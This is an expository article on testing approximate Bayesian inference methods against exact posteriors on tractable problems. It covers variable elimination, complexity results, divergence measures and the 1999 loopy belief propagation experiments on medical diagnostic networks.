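# Checking approximate Bayesian inference against exact posteriors on problems small enough to solve

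## Exact posteriors, approximate posteriors and the distance between them

Bayesian inference updates the probabilities of hypotheses using data. It requires a set of hypotheses, a probability for each before seeing the data, and the probability of the data if each hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule then determines the probability of each hypothesis given the data. Astronomers use Bayesian inference to infer the properties of a gravitational-wave source from one noisy signal, and diagnostic programs use it to rank diseases by a patient's symptoms.

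Bayes' rule requires a sum over every hypothesis, and most models of practical interest have too many hypotheses for anyone to compute that sum exactly. Researchers use approximations instead, but they cannot directly measure an approximation's error without the exact answer. They commonly test the approximation on problems small enough to solve. The evaluator computes the exact answer, runs the approximate system on the same problem and measures the gap. Researchers did this for a message-passing algorithm in 1999, and they have since done it for small transformers and for large language models. It is a separate question whether a small gap on solvable problems is evidence about unsolvable ones. That question matters for proposals such as the Scientist AI, a design for an AI system whose proponents argue that it would be accurate and safe because it would be close to a Bayesian posterior.

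### The distributions involved

The prior is the probability distribution over hypotheses before the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data under each hypothesis. To get the posterior, multiply each hypothesis's prior probability by the likelihood of what actually happened, then divide every product by the sum of all the products. In the notation of Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, where μ stands for the hypothesis and x for the data, this is

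p(μ | x) = p(μ) p(x | μ) / p(x).

The denominator p(x) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all hypotheses, or the integral if the hypotheses are continuous. Dax and colleagues call it the evidence. In the literature on Bayesian networks, "evidence" means the observed values, as it does from here on.

Often the hypotheses matter only for what they imply about the next observation. The posterior predictive is the average of the probabilities that the hypotheses assign to that observation, weighted by each hypothesis's posterior probability. A system can output a posterior predictive without listing any hypotheses, and most neural networks in this literature do this.

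Here, the exact posterior is the distribution that follows, up to rounding, from a fully specified prior and likelihood, even if the prior is a poor one. A system's approximation error is the distance between its stated distribution and the exact posterior for the same prior, likelihood and data. It doesn't measure how well the model describes the world. Evaluators sometimes compare against a numerical estimate that takes a lot of computation, such as a very long sampling run, because they have nothing better. The term "reference posterior" covers both exact posteriors and these estimates. The difference matters because, as Dax and colleagues point out, a reference method may itself have failed to converge.

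### A network solved by hand

A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph whose nodes are variables. Each node has a table of the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete assignment of values to the variables is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

A small example has three variables: burglary, earthquake and alarm. On a given night, a burglary and an earthquake each happen with probability 0.1, independently of each other. The alarm sounds if, and only if, at least one of them occurs. If the alarm sounds, how likely is it that there was a burglary?

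Four hypotheses cover every case.

| Burglary | Earthquake | Prior | Likelihood of the alarm | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.474 |
| no | yes | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.474 |
| yes | yes | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.053 |

The products sum to 0.19, the probability that the alarm sounds. The two rows with a burglary sum to 0.1, so P(burglary | alarm) = 0.1/0.19 = 0.526.

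If the radio then reports an earthquake, only the last two rows remain possible, with products 0.09 and 0.01, and the probability of a burglary falls back to its prior, 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. The earthquake fully explains the alarm, so the alarm is no longer evidence of a burglary. This is a useful test case because a crude rule such as "alarms raise the probability of burglary" is roughly right before the radio report but badly wrong after it.

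We can compute a posterior predictive in this example by adding another possible observation, a broken window. Suppose a window is broken with probability 0.8 if there was a burglary and 0.1 if there was not. Before the alarm, the probability of finding a broken window is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. After the alarm, with no news of an earthquake, it is 0.526 × 0.8 + 0.474 × 0.1, or about 0.47.

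### Three families with exact answers

Listing every row works for two unknowns, but with 30 yes-or-no unknowns the table has over a billion rows, and each further unknown doubles it. A tractable family is a set of problems with a feature that makes the full list unnecessary. Nearly all tests of approximate inference draw their problems from three such families.

For Bayesian networks the feature is the shape of the graph. The standard method is variable elimination. *Variable Elimination*, a chapter of the Ermon Group's Stanford course notes, explains it with a chain in which each variable depends only on the one before. To find the distribution of the last of n variables with k values each, the naive approach sums over k^(n−1) assignments. But the first variable appears in only two tables, its own prior and the second variable's table. Variable elimination multiplies these two tables and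 sums over the first variable, which leaves a table with one entry for each value of the second variable. The problem is now the same, with one fewer variable. Each step takes on the order of k² operations, so the whole chain takes on the order of n·k² rather than k^n. For 30 binary variables, that is about 120 multiplications instead of a sum with 537 million terms.

The general algorithm repeats this for any graph. It first fixes the observed variables at their values and chooses an order for the variables to be eliminated. For each of these in turn, it multiplies together all the tables that contain the variable, sums it out, and puts the resulting table back with the rest. In the alarm network, fixing the alarm at "sounding" and eliminating the earthquake gives a table with the entry 1 for "burglary", since a burglary sets off the alarm with or without an earthquake, and 0.1 for "no burglary".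 Multiplying by the burglary's prior gives 0.1 and 0.09, and dividing 0.1 by their sum gives 0.526 again.

The running time depends on the size of the largest intermediate table. If that table has M variables, the running time is of order n·k^(M+1), so a bad elimination order can make the computation prohibitively slow. The Ermon Group give the example of a network in which an exam's difficulty and a student's intelligence determine a grade, and the grade determines the quality of a reference letter. Eliminating variables from the causes down takes at most order k³ time per step. Eliminating the grade first puts all its neighbours in one table and takes order k⁴ time, which would rise to k⁵ if the student's SAT score also influenced the grade. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so in practice people use heuristics, such as eliminating next the variable with the fewest neighbours.

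Even the best elimination order is limited by the network's treewidth, which Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) define in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*. Connecting all pairs of parents that share a child and dropping the arrows gives the moralised graph. One then adds edges until every loop of more than three variables has a shortcut across it, finds the largest group of variables that are all connected to one another, and subtracts one from its size. The treewidth is the smallest number obtainable over all ways of adding the edges, and it equals M under the best elimination order. A chain has treewidth 1. The alarm network has treewidth 2, because burglary, earthquake and their shared child form a triangle in the moralised graph. A network whose moralised graph contains a grid of 100 by 100 variables has treewidth at least 100,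 so variable elimination needs a table with at least 2^100 entries.

The junction tree algorithm answers all queries without a separate run of variable elimination for each. It arranges the groups of mutually connected variables into a tree in which any variable shared by two groups also appears in every group on the path between them. In an example from the Oxford lecture notes *Junction Trees and Message Passing*, the groups {2, 4, 5} and {4, 6} share variable 4, and the group {2, 3, 4} between them also contains it. Each group then passes its neighbour a table with the unshared variables summed out, first towards a chosen root and then back outwards. According to the Ermon Group's *Junction Tree Algorithm*, this amounts to two runs of variable elimination that store their intermediate tables, after which a query about any single variable takes constant time. Evaluators often use this algorithm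 to compute the exact posteriors they report for small Bayesian networks.

Inference is efficient when treewidth is low, because it takes time linear in the size of the network and exponential only in the treewidth. Kwisthout and colleagues showed that low treewidth is also necessary, in the sense that no algorithm can solve arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis fails. This hypothesis is the conjecture that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. Their result leaves open the possibility that some particular class of high-treewidth networks has another feature that an algorithm could exploit.

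The second family is conjugate models, in which the posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior, so updating changes only a few numbers and doesn't require computing the denominator. Suppose the nightly burglary rate is unknown and has a Beta(a, b) prior. After h nights with a burglary and t without, the posterior is Beta(a + h, b + t), and the predictive probability of a burglary tomorrow is (a + h)/(a + b + h + t). Starting from the flat prior Beta(1, 1), one burglary in ten nights gives 2/12, or 0.167.

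Tests of neural networks often use a conjugate model, linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior on the weights. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses it with a noise variance of 0.25 and three weights, each with prior mean 0 and variance 1. With only one such weight, an observation y = 1 at input x = 1 adds a precision (the inverse of variance) of 4 to the prior's precision of 1. The posterior therefore has variance 1/5 = 0.2 and mean 4/5 = 0.8, and the prediction for another measurement at the same input has mean 0.8 and variance 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45. With more weights, the same update requires inverting a matrix.

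The third family consists of enumerable hypothesis spaces, which are finite and small enough that every hypothesis can be scored. The posterior probability of each hypothesis is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products over all hypotheses. If the data are noise-free and the hypotheses start out equally probable, this reduces to counting the hypotheses that fit the data. Suppose the unknown is a one-to-one matching between the inputs 1, 2, 3 and the outputs 1, 2, 3, with all six matchings equally probable. After we observe that input 1 goes to output 2, two matchings remain, so input 2 goes to output 1 or output 3 with probability 1/2 each.

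Symmetry can make exact counting possible even when there are far too many hypotheses for a computer to list. Agarwal and colleagues use matchings of 20 items, of which there are about 2.4 × 10^18. After k − 1 revealed pairs, the answer for a new input is uniformly distributed over the 20 − k + 1 outputs not yet seen, so the matchings don't have to be listed. In another of their tasks, a hidden state changes at random from step to step and emits a symbol each time. The exact posterior for this task comes from variable elimination on a chain. The tractable families therefore consist of problems with exploitable structure, some of which have enormous hypothesis spaces.

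### What the hardness theorems rule out

Even a cleverer algorithm than variable elimination almost certainly could not solve every network in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the problem). Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in arbitrary Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would also solve every problem in the class NP in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists. Huggins notes in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013) that the size of the problem here is the total size of the probability tables.

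Exact inference in Bayesian networks is hard in general because a network can encode a Boolean formula. Each of the formula's n variables becomes a root node that is true with probability 1/2, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a node whose table is the truth table of that connective. The node for the whole formula is then true with probability s/2^n, where s is the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) uses the example "neither x₁ nor x₂, and not x₃", which only one of the eight assignments satisfies, so the probability is 1/8. Deciding whether the probability exceeds zero is equivalent to deciding whether the formula has a solution, which is the original NP-complete problem. Computing the probability exactly also gives the number of solutions, and complexity theorists believe that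 counting them is much harder still.

An approximate answer may still be possible, depending on whether the approximation is absolute or relative and whether the query conditions on evidence. Informal summaries tend to omit these distinctions. An absolute approximation lies within ε of the true probability, while a relative one lies within a factor of 1 + ε of it, which is more demanding when the probability is small.

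Without evidence, absolute approximation is easy. One can sample the variables from their tables, parents before children, and count how often the event occurs. The number of samples needed depends on the tolerated error and not on the network. Relative approximation is NP-hard for any ε, even without evidence, because it would reveal whether the probability is zero.

With evidence, even absolute approximation becomes hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate P(h | e) within any absolute error ε < 1/2 on arbitrary networks. Kwisthout notes that their proof needs only one evidence variable and at most three parents per node. The bound of 1/2 cannot be raised, because answering 0.5 without looking at the network is always within 1/2 of the truth. In the worst case, then, no efficient method is guaranteed to do better than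 that constant answer. Huggins states that even a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that achieves this accuracy with high probability would imply NP ⊆ RP, which complexity theorists also regard as very unlikely.

A small construction shows how a single observation can make approximation hard. It takes the logic network above for a formula with n variables and adds a coin Z that is true with probability 1/2 and a rare event R with probability 1/2^(2n). The evidence variable is true if Z and the formula are both true, or if Z is false and R occurs. When the evidence variable is observed to be true and the formula has no solution, only the second case is possible, so P(Z | evidence) is exactly 0. If the formula has even one solution, the first case is at least 2^n times as probable as the second, so P(Z | evidence) is nearly 1. Conditioning thus turns a tiny difference in prior probability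 into a posterior difference of nearly 1. An algorithm with error reliably below 1/2 could tell these posteriors apart and so decide whether the formula has a solution.

Sampling has the same problem. The simplest method draws samples from the whole network and discards those that contradict the evidence. In the burglary case, 19 samples in 100 remain. If the evidence is that a formula is true, and the formula has 60 variables and only one solution, about one sample in 10^18 remains.

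However, Dagum and Luby (1997) proved in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that efficient approximation is possible on networks without extreme conditional probabilities. They measure extremeness with the local variance bound, B. For each value of each variable, they divide the highest probability it has under any setting of the variable's parents by the lowest, and B is the largest of these ratios. A small probability does not by itself raise B. For example, a root node has no parents, so its ratio is 1 however improbable its values are. An alarm that sounds with probability 0.999 when something has happened and 0.001 when nothing has gives a ratio of 999. The alarm in the worked example never sounds without a cause, so its ratio is infinite.

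Huggins gives this as the only condition. Kwisthout states the conditions more fully: a randomised algorithm achieves relative error ε efficiently when B, the number of evidence variables and ε are all bounded, and B then needs to cover only the query and evidence variables. The bound on the number of evidence variables matters because the algorithm is a variant of likelihood weighting, which holds the observed variables fixed and weights each sample by how probable those observations were under it. Each observation can change the weight by a factor of up to B, so with B = 2 and 30 observations the weights may differ by a factor of about a billion, and the answer then depends on only a few samples. If the number of evidence variables is unbounded, the problem is again NP-hard for every B > 1 and every absolute error below 1/2.

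These conditions differ in kind from low treewidth. A large, densely connected network with mild probabilities may be infeasible to solve exactly and still allow an approximation with a guarantee, while the three-node alarm network violates the condition on B but can be solved by hand in a minute. The hardness theorems all concern algorithms that must handle every network in a class, so a particular network in that class can still be easy. This also matters when asking whether agreement measured on tractable problems transfers to intractable ones.

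### Measuring the error

To compare a system's answer q with the exact posterior p, the evaluator has to express the difference as a number. Several measures are in use, and they can give very different results.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL divergence for short, is the average log ratio of two distributions, taken under the first:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log₂ [p(i)/q(i)].

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Suppose a system answers 0.3 to the burglary question, whose exact answer is 0.526. Then KL(p‖q) = 0.526 × log₂(0.526/0.3) + 0.474 × log₂(0.474/0.7) = 0.427 − 0.267 = 0.16 bits. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits. Papers in this field use both units, sometimes side by side.

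Reversing the arguments changes little in this example, giving 0.151 bits, but the two directions can differ greatly when one of the distributions contains a zero. If a system puts all its probability on "burglary, no earthquake" in the table above, it ignores an equally probable hypothesis. KL(p‖q) is then infinite, because q gives probability 0 to something that may well be true, while KL(q‖p) is only 1.08 bits. If a system instead gets the proportions right among the three possible hypotheses but leaves 0.01 on the impossible one, an alarm without a cause, KL(p‖q) is only 0.014 bits and KL(q‖p) is infinite. The forward direction, with the exact posterior first, penalises missing hypotheses, while the reverse direction penalises giving probability to impossible ones. A system can therefore have a small reverse divergence even if it has overlooked part of the answer altogether.

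Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of individual outcomes, lies between 0 and 1, and is symmetric. If a binary variable has probability 0.3 under one distribution and 0.526 under the other, the distance is 0.226. It stays finite even when one distribution gives an outcome probability zero, which makes it easy to average, but large relative errors on rare events barely change it. If an accident has exact probability 0.001 and a system answers 0.00001, the answer is wrong by a factor of 100, yet the total variation distance is under 0.001. The KL divergence is also small, at 0.005 bits. Someone who cares about accidents needs the relative error, which is the more demanding criterion in the hardness theorems.

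By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence in nats is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. In the example, this lower bound is 2 × 0.226² = 0.102 nats, or 0.148 bits. The actual divergences, 0.160 and 0.151 bits, are just above it. Readers can use the inequality to check a paper that reports both measures.

Many evaluations compare only marginals, the probabilities of single variables. *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (Murphy, Weiss and Jordan, 1999), for example, compares an algorithm's marginals with those of the junction tree. Marginals are often what a user wants, but they omit how the variables depend on one another. Given the alarm, burglary and earthquake each have probability 0.526. A system that reports both numbers correctly but treats the two events as independent has no error in its marginals, yet it gives probability 0.474² = 0.224 to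 "neither happened", which is impossible, and 0.277 to "both happened", where the exact figure is 0.053. The total variation distance between the joint distributions is 0.449 and the KL divergence is 0.75 bits, both far larger than for the system that answered 0.3 on its single question.

The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), measures in bits how spread out the distribution is. The error in entropy is the difference between the entropy of a system's distribution and that of the exact posterior. It gives one interpretable number per prediction, but it is the weakest of these measures because entropy does not depend on which outcome has which probability. For example, the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both have an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the error in entropy is zero, even though the total variation distance between them is 0.8 and the KL divergence is 2.54 bits.

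Agarwal and colleagues use mean absolute entropy error as their main metric. They concede that matching entropy is not sufficient in general, but argue that the structure of their tasks leaves few wrong distributions with the right entropy. For the matching task, this is hard to accept as a matter of logic, since a uniform distribution over five wrong outputs has the same entropy as one over the five right ones. But they also report KL divergence and total variation against the exact posterior, and those measures alone can support the claim that the distributions agree.

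An error of 0.16 bits on each of 100 problems has the same mean over problems as an error of 16 bits on one and zero on the rest. Dax and colleagues remark that no way of aggregating errors suits every purpose, since some users can tolerate an occasional very large error and others can't.

### Log loss, calibration and why the exact posterior is needed

All of these measures need the exact posterior. In ordinary machine learning nobody has it, and the evaluator scores a system on what actually happened. The usual score is log loss, −log₂ q(outcome), the number of bits by which the outcome surprised the system. If the outcomes follow p, then the expected log loss is

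−Σ p(i) log₂ q(i) = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i) + Σ p(i) log₂ [p(i)/q(i)],

which is the entropy of the exact posterior plus KL(p‖q). The first term is uncertainty that no system could remove. The second is the system's own error, and it is the forward KL divergence of the previous paragraphs. For the burglary, the entropy is 0.998 bits, and the answer 0.3 has an expected loss of 1.158 bits, the extra 0.160 being its distance from 0.526.

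This decomposition explains why training on log loss can produce Bayesian predictions. The entropy term does not depend on q, so the loss is lowest when the KL term is zero, which happens only when q equals p. Agarwal and colleagues give the result for prediction from examples: when tasks are drawn from a prior, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the posterior predictive. The theorem assumes unlimited data and capacity. It holds for any architecture, so we cannot use it to determine whether a given network reaches the optimum or comes close.

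The loss alone doesn't show how close a network is to the exact posterior. A network with a loss of 1.158 bits could be perfect at a question with 1.158 bits of inherent uncertainty, or poor at an easier one. Dax and colleagues note that for networks trained to output posteriors, the training loss gives the average KL divergence only up to an unknown constant. On a tractable family, the evaluator can compute this constant, which is the entropy of the exact posterior, and subtract it from the loss to get the error.

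Evaluators can check calibration, the property that events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time, from answers and outcomes alone. This catches some errors, such as a system answering 0.3 every time the alarm sounds when there is a burglary in 52.6% of those cases. But a calibrated system can still be far from the exact posterior. Suppose the exact posterior is 0.9 for half of the questions and 0.1 for the other half. A system that answers 0.5 to all of them is calibrated, because half of the events happen. Its log loss is 1 bit per question, of which 0.469 bits are unavoidable. The other 0.531 bits come from ignoring the differences between questions.

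If the exact posterior were instead 0.5 for every question, the same system would give the same answers, half of the events would still happen, and the log loss would still be 1 bit. But all of that loss would now be unavoidable, and the system would be perfect. Its answers, calibration curve and loss are identical in the two tests, so they can be distinguished only by using the exact posterior. More refined calibration tests on simulated data exist, but Dax and colleagues note that passing almost any validation method of this sort is necessary but not sufficient for accurate inference.

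An evaluator without the exact posterior can also look for a better predictor. In the first test, a predictor that used the ignored information could bring the loss down towards 0.469 bits, which would prove the constant answer deficient. In the second test, no predictor would improve on 1 bit. But predictors may also fail to improve in the first test if the information is hard to extract, and without the exact posterior the evaluator cannot tell whether they failed for that reason or because there was no information to use.

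## Belief propagation on four Bayesian networks

Belief propagation computes the posterior marginals of a Bayesian network by passing small tables, called messages, between neighbouring variables. Judea Pearl published it in the early 1980s for networks without loops, where it is exact. A loop is a closed path along the arrows, regardless of their direction, so a directed acyclic graph can have many. The algorithm also runs on networks with loops, but its answers are then approximate and it may never converge. In 1999, Murphy and colleagues compared its answers with exact marginals on four networks. The answers closely matched the exact marginals on three networks, but the algorithm failed completely on the fourth, and the researchers ran further experiments to find out why.

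### How the messages work

A message concerns one variable and contains one number for each of that variable's values. A parent sends its child the probabilities of the parent's own values, given the evidence on the parent's side of the link. A child sends its parent the probability of the evidence on the child's side, for each value the parent might have. Pearl wrote π for messages that go down the arrows and λ for messages that go up. The belief in a value x of a variable X is the algorithm's estimate of its posterior probability:

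BEL(x) = α π(x) λ(x).

Here λ(x) is the product of the messages from X's children. To get π(x), one multiplies the entries for x in X's probability table by the messages from the parents and sums over the parents' values. The constant α makes the beliefs sum to 1.

Ajroud, Omri and colleagues (2012), in *Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks*, set out the procedure for a network without loops. In outline:

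1. Give each observed variable a 1 for its observed value and a 0 for every other value. Give each variable without parents its prior, and each unobserved variable without children a 1 for every value.
2. Once a variable has messages from all its neighbours except one, compute its message to that one. A message to a child multiplies π(x) by the messages from the other children. A message to a parent multiplies λ(x) by the variable's probability table and the other parents' messages, then sums out everything except that parent.
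3. When all the messages have arrived, compute the beliefs.

Suppose the alarm in the three-variable network sounds. The earthquake variable sends its prior to the alarm, and the alarm then sends the burglary variable a message of 1 for "burglary" and 0.1 for "no burglary". This is the same table that variable elimination produced, so the belief in a burglary is again the exact 0.526. If there is also a broken window, the burglary variable receives a second message of 0.8 for "burglary" and 0.1 for "no burglary". Multiplying its prior by both messages gives 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, so the belief rises to 0.90.

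Multiplying the two messages is correct because the network has no loops. Removing the burglary variable would leave the window in one piece of the network and the alarm in another, so the two messages summarise evidence that is independent once we know whether there was a burglary. Each message also leaves out what its recipient sent, so no evidence returns to its source and gets counted twice. If all variables update in parallel, the beliefs become exact after as many rounds as there are links between the two most distant variables.

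### What goes wrong with loops

Now suppose that two neighbours each wake with probability 0.8 if there is a burglary and 0.1 if there is not, and that the police get a call if at least one of them wakes. The burglary, the two neighbours and the call form a loop. When the police get a call, the exact probability of a burglary is 0.096/0.267 = 0.36, but belief propagation converges to 0.42. The burglary variable receives a message through each neighbour, and the algorithm multiplies the two messages as if they were independent evidence, although both carry evidence from the same call.

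On networks with loops, the algorithm is usually called loopy belief propagation. It starts with every message set to ones and updates them all repeatedly until the beliefs stop changing. Pearl warned that messages might circulate indefinitely and that even a stable result would not represent the posterior, but he still recommended the method as an approximation. Interest grew in the 1990s when researchers showed that the decoder for turbo codes, a very successful family of error-correcting codes, was equivalent to belief propagation on a network with loops.

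In 1999 the theory mostly covered networks with a single loop. On these networks, the algorithm converges unless all the conditional probabilities are deterministic, and its error is smaller when it converges faster. If the hidden variables are binary, it also correctly identifies the more probable value of each variable in the loop, even when it gets the probability wrong, as with 0.42 and 0.36 above. Networks with many loops still lack a general guarantee of convergence, according to *A Bregman ADMM for Bethe variational problem* (2025). Murphy and colleagues wanted to know whether the method worked widely or turbo codes were a special case.

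### Three networks on which it worked

| Network | Structure | Probabilities | Evidence | Average rounds to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PYRAMID | Binary variables in layers, with local links between layers | Random, uniform on [0, 1] | Bottom layer, sampled from the network | 10.2 |
| toyQMR | Diseases above findings, each possible link present with probability 0.5 | Random, with disease priors uniform on [0, 1] | Findings, sampled from the network | 8.65 |
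| ALARM | Medical experts' network for monitoring intensive-care patients | Fixed, from a public repository | All variables without children | 14.55 |
| QMR-DT | About 600 diseases above about 4,000 findings | Fixed, from statistics and expert knowledge | Findings of four difficult medical cases | Never converged |

PYRAMID and toyQMR were small enough for the junction tree algorithm to give exact marginals, and Murphy and colleagues also had exact marginals for ALARM. They counted a run as converged when no belief changed by more than 0.0001 between rounds. Belief propagation converged in every run on these three networks, and its beliefs correlated closely with the exact marginals.

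For comparison, they ran likelihood weighting, a sampling method, with 200 samples. The computation required was within a factor of ten of belief propagation's. On ALARM, its estimates correlated rather weakly with the exact marginals, but the correlation improved considerably with 1,000 samples.

Many of the exact marginals in the three networks were well away from 0 and 1. The posterior of an error-correcting code, by contrast, is usually concentrated on one message. This suggests that belief propagation can work even without such a concentrated posterior. The three networks also contained many small loops, so the success did not depend on loops being long.

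Murphy and colleagues presented the agreement as scatterplots of approximate against exact marginals, without a KL divergence or total variation distance. A scatterplot shows gross errors clearly. A correlation is weaker evidence because it can be high even when every belief is somewhat too extreme, an error that double counting tends to produce. The results therefore support calling the approximate marginals "close" on these networks, but they don't measure how close.

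### The medical network

QMR-DT is a probabilistic version of Quick Medical Reference, a diagnostic system. Its findings follow a noisy-OR rule. Each disease that is present has its own chance of causing a finding, and the finding is absent only if none of these diseases and no unlisted cause produces it. Each finding has many possible causes, so the graph is dense. In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, Jaakkola and Jordan (2011, first published in 1999) calculated that the largest group of mutually connected variables in the moralised graph had a median size of 151.5 over their test cases, which is too large for a junction tree to be practical.

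QUICKSCORE, an exact method David Heckerman published in 1989, uses the noisy-OR rule instead. The probability of a negative finding is a product with one factor per disease, so negative findings only rescale each disease's prior and add almost no computation. The probability of a positive finding is 1 minus such a product. Multiplying out k of these gives 2^k terms, each easy to sum over the diseases. Twenty positive findings give about a million terms, and 36 give about 69 billion.

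The 48 available cases came from clinicopathologic conferences and were difficult, generally involving several diseases. They had a median of 36 positive findings and a maximum of 61, and Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that QUICKSCORE would take an average of 50 years to solve one. Exact inference was feasible for only four. Murphy and colleagues describe these four as having fewer than 20 positive findings, but Jaakkola and Jordan list counts of 20, 10, 19 and 19.

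Belief propagation did not converge on any of the four. After about two rounds, the beliefs for nearly all the diseases began alternating between two distinct values. The exact posterior was often between these values, but not always. The two values could not be used to estimate it reliably.

Jaakkola and Jordan's own approximation did work on these four cases. It replaces the terms for some of the positive findings with simpler expressions that bound them and treats the rest exactly. With eight findings treated exactly, it took 0.11 seconds on average, against 26.9 seconds for QUICKSCORE, and its top 23 diseases included the 20 most probable.

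The other 44 cases had no exact answer to compare any method against. Jaakkola and Jordan tried to build a reference posterior from two independent sampling runs of 400,000 samples each, but the runs gave very different probabilities for many diseases. They also computed firm upper and lower bounds on the likelihood of the findings. The likelihood estimates from both runs fell approximately within those bounds in only 24 of the 48 cases, and they tentatively accepted the sampled posteriors for those 24 as a reference.

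### Why it oscillated

QMR-DT differs from toyQMR in two ways that could explain the results. It is much larger, and its disease priors were typically around 0.001, while those in toyQMR were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Murphy and colleagues separated the two explanations by changing the priors in both networks.

In toyQMR they drew the priors from the range [0, U] and varied U. They set each finding to positive or negative at random, because with low priors nearly all sampled findings would have been negative, making the problem trivial. When U was small, belief propagation rarely converged on toyQMR and showed the same oscillation as on the large network. They then gave the full QMR-DT network random priors from [0, 1] and changed nothing else, keeping its size, its links and the four sets of findings. Belief propagation now converged on all four cases, and its beliefs correlated very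 well with the exact ones from QUICKSCORE.

This is strong evidence that size alone did not cause the failure, since the large network could converge and the small one could oscillate. It did not make the method usable for medicine, however, because a network in which diseases have an average prior of 0.5 no longer describes real patients. Like low priors, weak links between diseases and findings also caused oscillation.

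Low priors and weak links both make positive findings improbable. Murphy and colleagues therefore conjectured that the algorithm oscillated because the evidence, with its many positive findings, was very untypical of the network. To test this, they changed PYRAMID so that each bottom variable was "on" with a probability of about 0.9, then set those variables to "on" with a probability of only 0.5 or 0.1. Belief propagation still converged in 98 of 100 runs, and in all 100 with a looser threshold of 0.001. They concluded that something else must explain the oscillation. That seems a little too strong, because PYRAMID has a different structure. The experiment shows that untypical evidence does not cause oscillation in every network, but it could still be part of the cause in networks of diseases and findings.

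The study left the mechanism open, but one can reproduce the effect by hand with two diseases and three findings. Each disease causes each finding with probability 0.5, nothing else causes them, and all three findings are positive. Both priors are 0.001, and each round consists of messages from the diseases to the findings and back. At the start, both diseases are believed almost certainly absent. But each finding must have a cause, so its message to each disease is strong evidence for that disease, and the three messages together raise both beliefs to nearly 1. In the next round, the other disease already explains each finding almost certainly, so the messages to each disease are weak and both beliefs fall to 0.003. The beliefs keep alternating between these values, while the exact posterior of each disease is 0.50. With priors of 0.5, the same network settles at 0.855, not far from the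 exact 0.814.

### Two attempted repairs

The simplest remedy is to average the two values a belief alternates between. In the five-variable example the average is right, but only because the two diseases are interchangeable. On QMR-DT, averaging gave very poor results because the exact posteriors were usually not near the midpoint.

Murphy and colleagues also tried "momentum", which replaces each new message with a weighted average of the new and previous ones:

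(1 − μ) × new message + μ × previous message.

If this procedure converges, it converges to a fixed point of the original algorithm. Momentum can therefore help the algorithm converge, but it can't make the fixed point more accurate. In the five-variable example, applying momentum to the diseases' messages with μ = 0.5 gives a belief of 0.54, close to the exact 0.50. On QMR-DT, with μ = 0.1, three of the four cases converged to within 0.001 and the fourth kept oscillating. Several of the beliefs in the three converged cases were far from the exact ones.

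Every run without momentum that converged in the study gave a good approximation, so Murphy and colleagues suggested that users could treat convergence as a sign that the method suits a problem. But some runs with momentum converged and were still badly wrong, so the 1999 evidence gives no reason to trust such a run merely because it converged. This still matters because momentum is now in common use, usually under the name damping, which *Equivariant Neural Belief Propagation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) calls "a widely used heuristic".

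### Networks that learn the messages

One response to these failures is generalised belief propagation, which passes messages between clusters of variables so that short loops fall inside a cluster. This work continues with *Belief propagation for networks with loops* (2025), which presents a faster method that is also exact on a wider family of networks. Another response is to train a neural network to pass the messages. The training examples need correct answers, so researchers usually train on small graphs, where they can compute exact marginals, and test on larger ones.

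*Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models by Graph Neural Networks* (Yoon, Liao and colleagues, 2018) is an early example. A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for each node of a graph and repeatedly updates it from the neighbours' lists. It uses the same learned functions on every link, so it can run on a graph of any size. The graphical models in the paper were undirected and had binary variables, with a random number for each linked pair that made the two variables tend to agree or disagree. The training set had 1,300 nine-variable models, 100 for each of 13 graph shapes. Each model has only 512 possible states, so Yoon and colleagues could list them all to get exact marginals.

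They then tested the networks on 16-variable graphs, whose 65,536 states can still be enumerated exactly. On graphs with many loops, the learned messages were far more accurate than belief propagation, in some cases with less than a tenth of its KL divergence. Belief propagation remained better on 16-variable graphs with a single loop, and one of the two network designs did poorly on nearly fully connected graphs. The networks and belief propagation both became less accurate as graphs grew from 9 to 16 variables and as random graphs became denser.

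Fei and Pitkow (2021), in *Generalization of graph network inferences in higher-order graphical models*, took this further with a network trained only on graphs of 10 variables. They tested it on Gaussian models, among others, whose exact marginals can be computed at much larger sizes by inverting a matrix. At 10 variables, the network's mean squared error was about 30 times smaller than that of belief propagation. The network kept an advantage up to 30 variables, but not in the larger tests, which went up to 50. Without exact marginals above 30 variables, nobody would have seen the advantage disappear. The comparison also excluded the graphs on which belief propagation failed to converge, more than a quarter of the total. On Gaussian trees, which have no loops, the network lost no accuracy at 50 variables.

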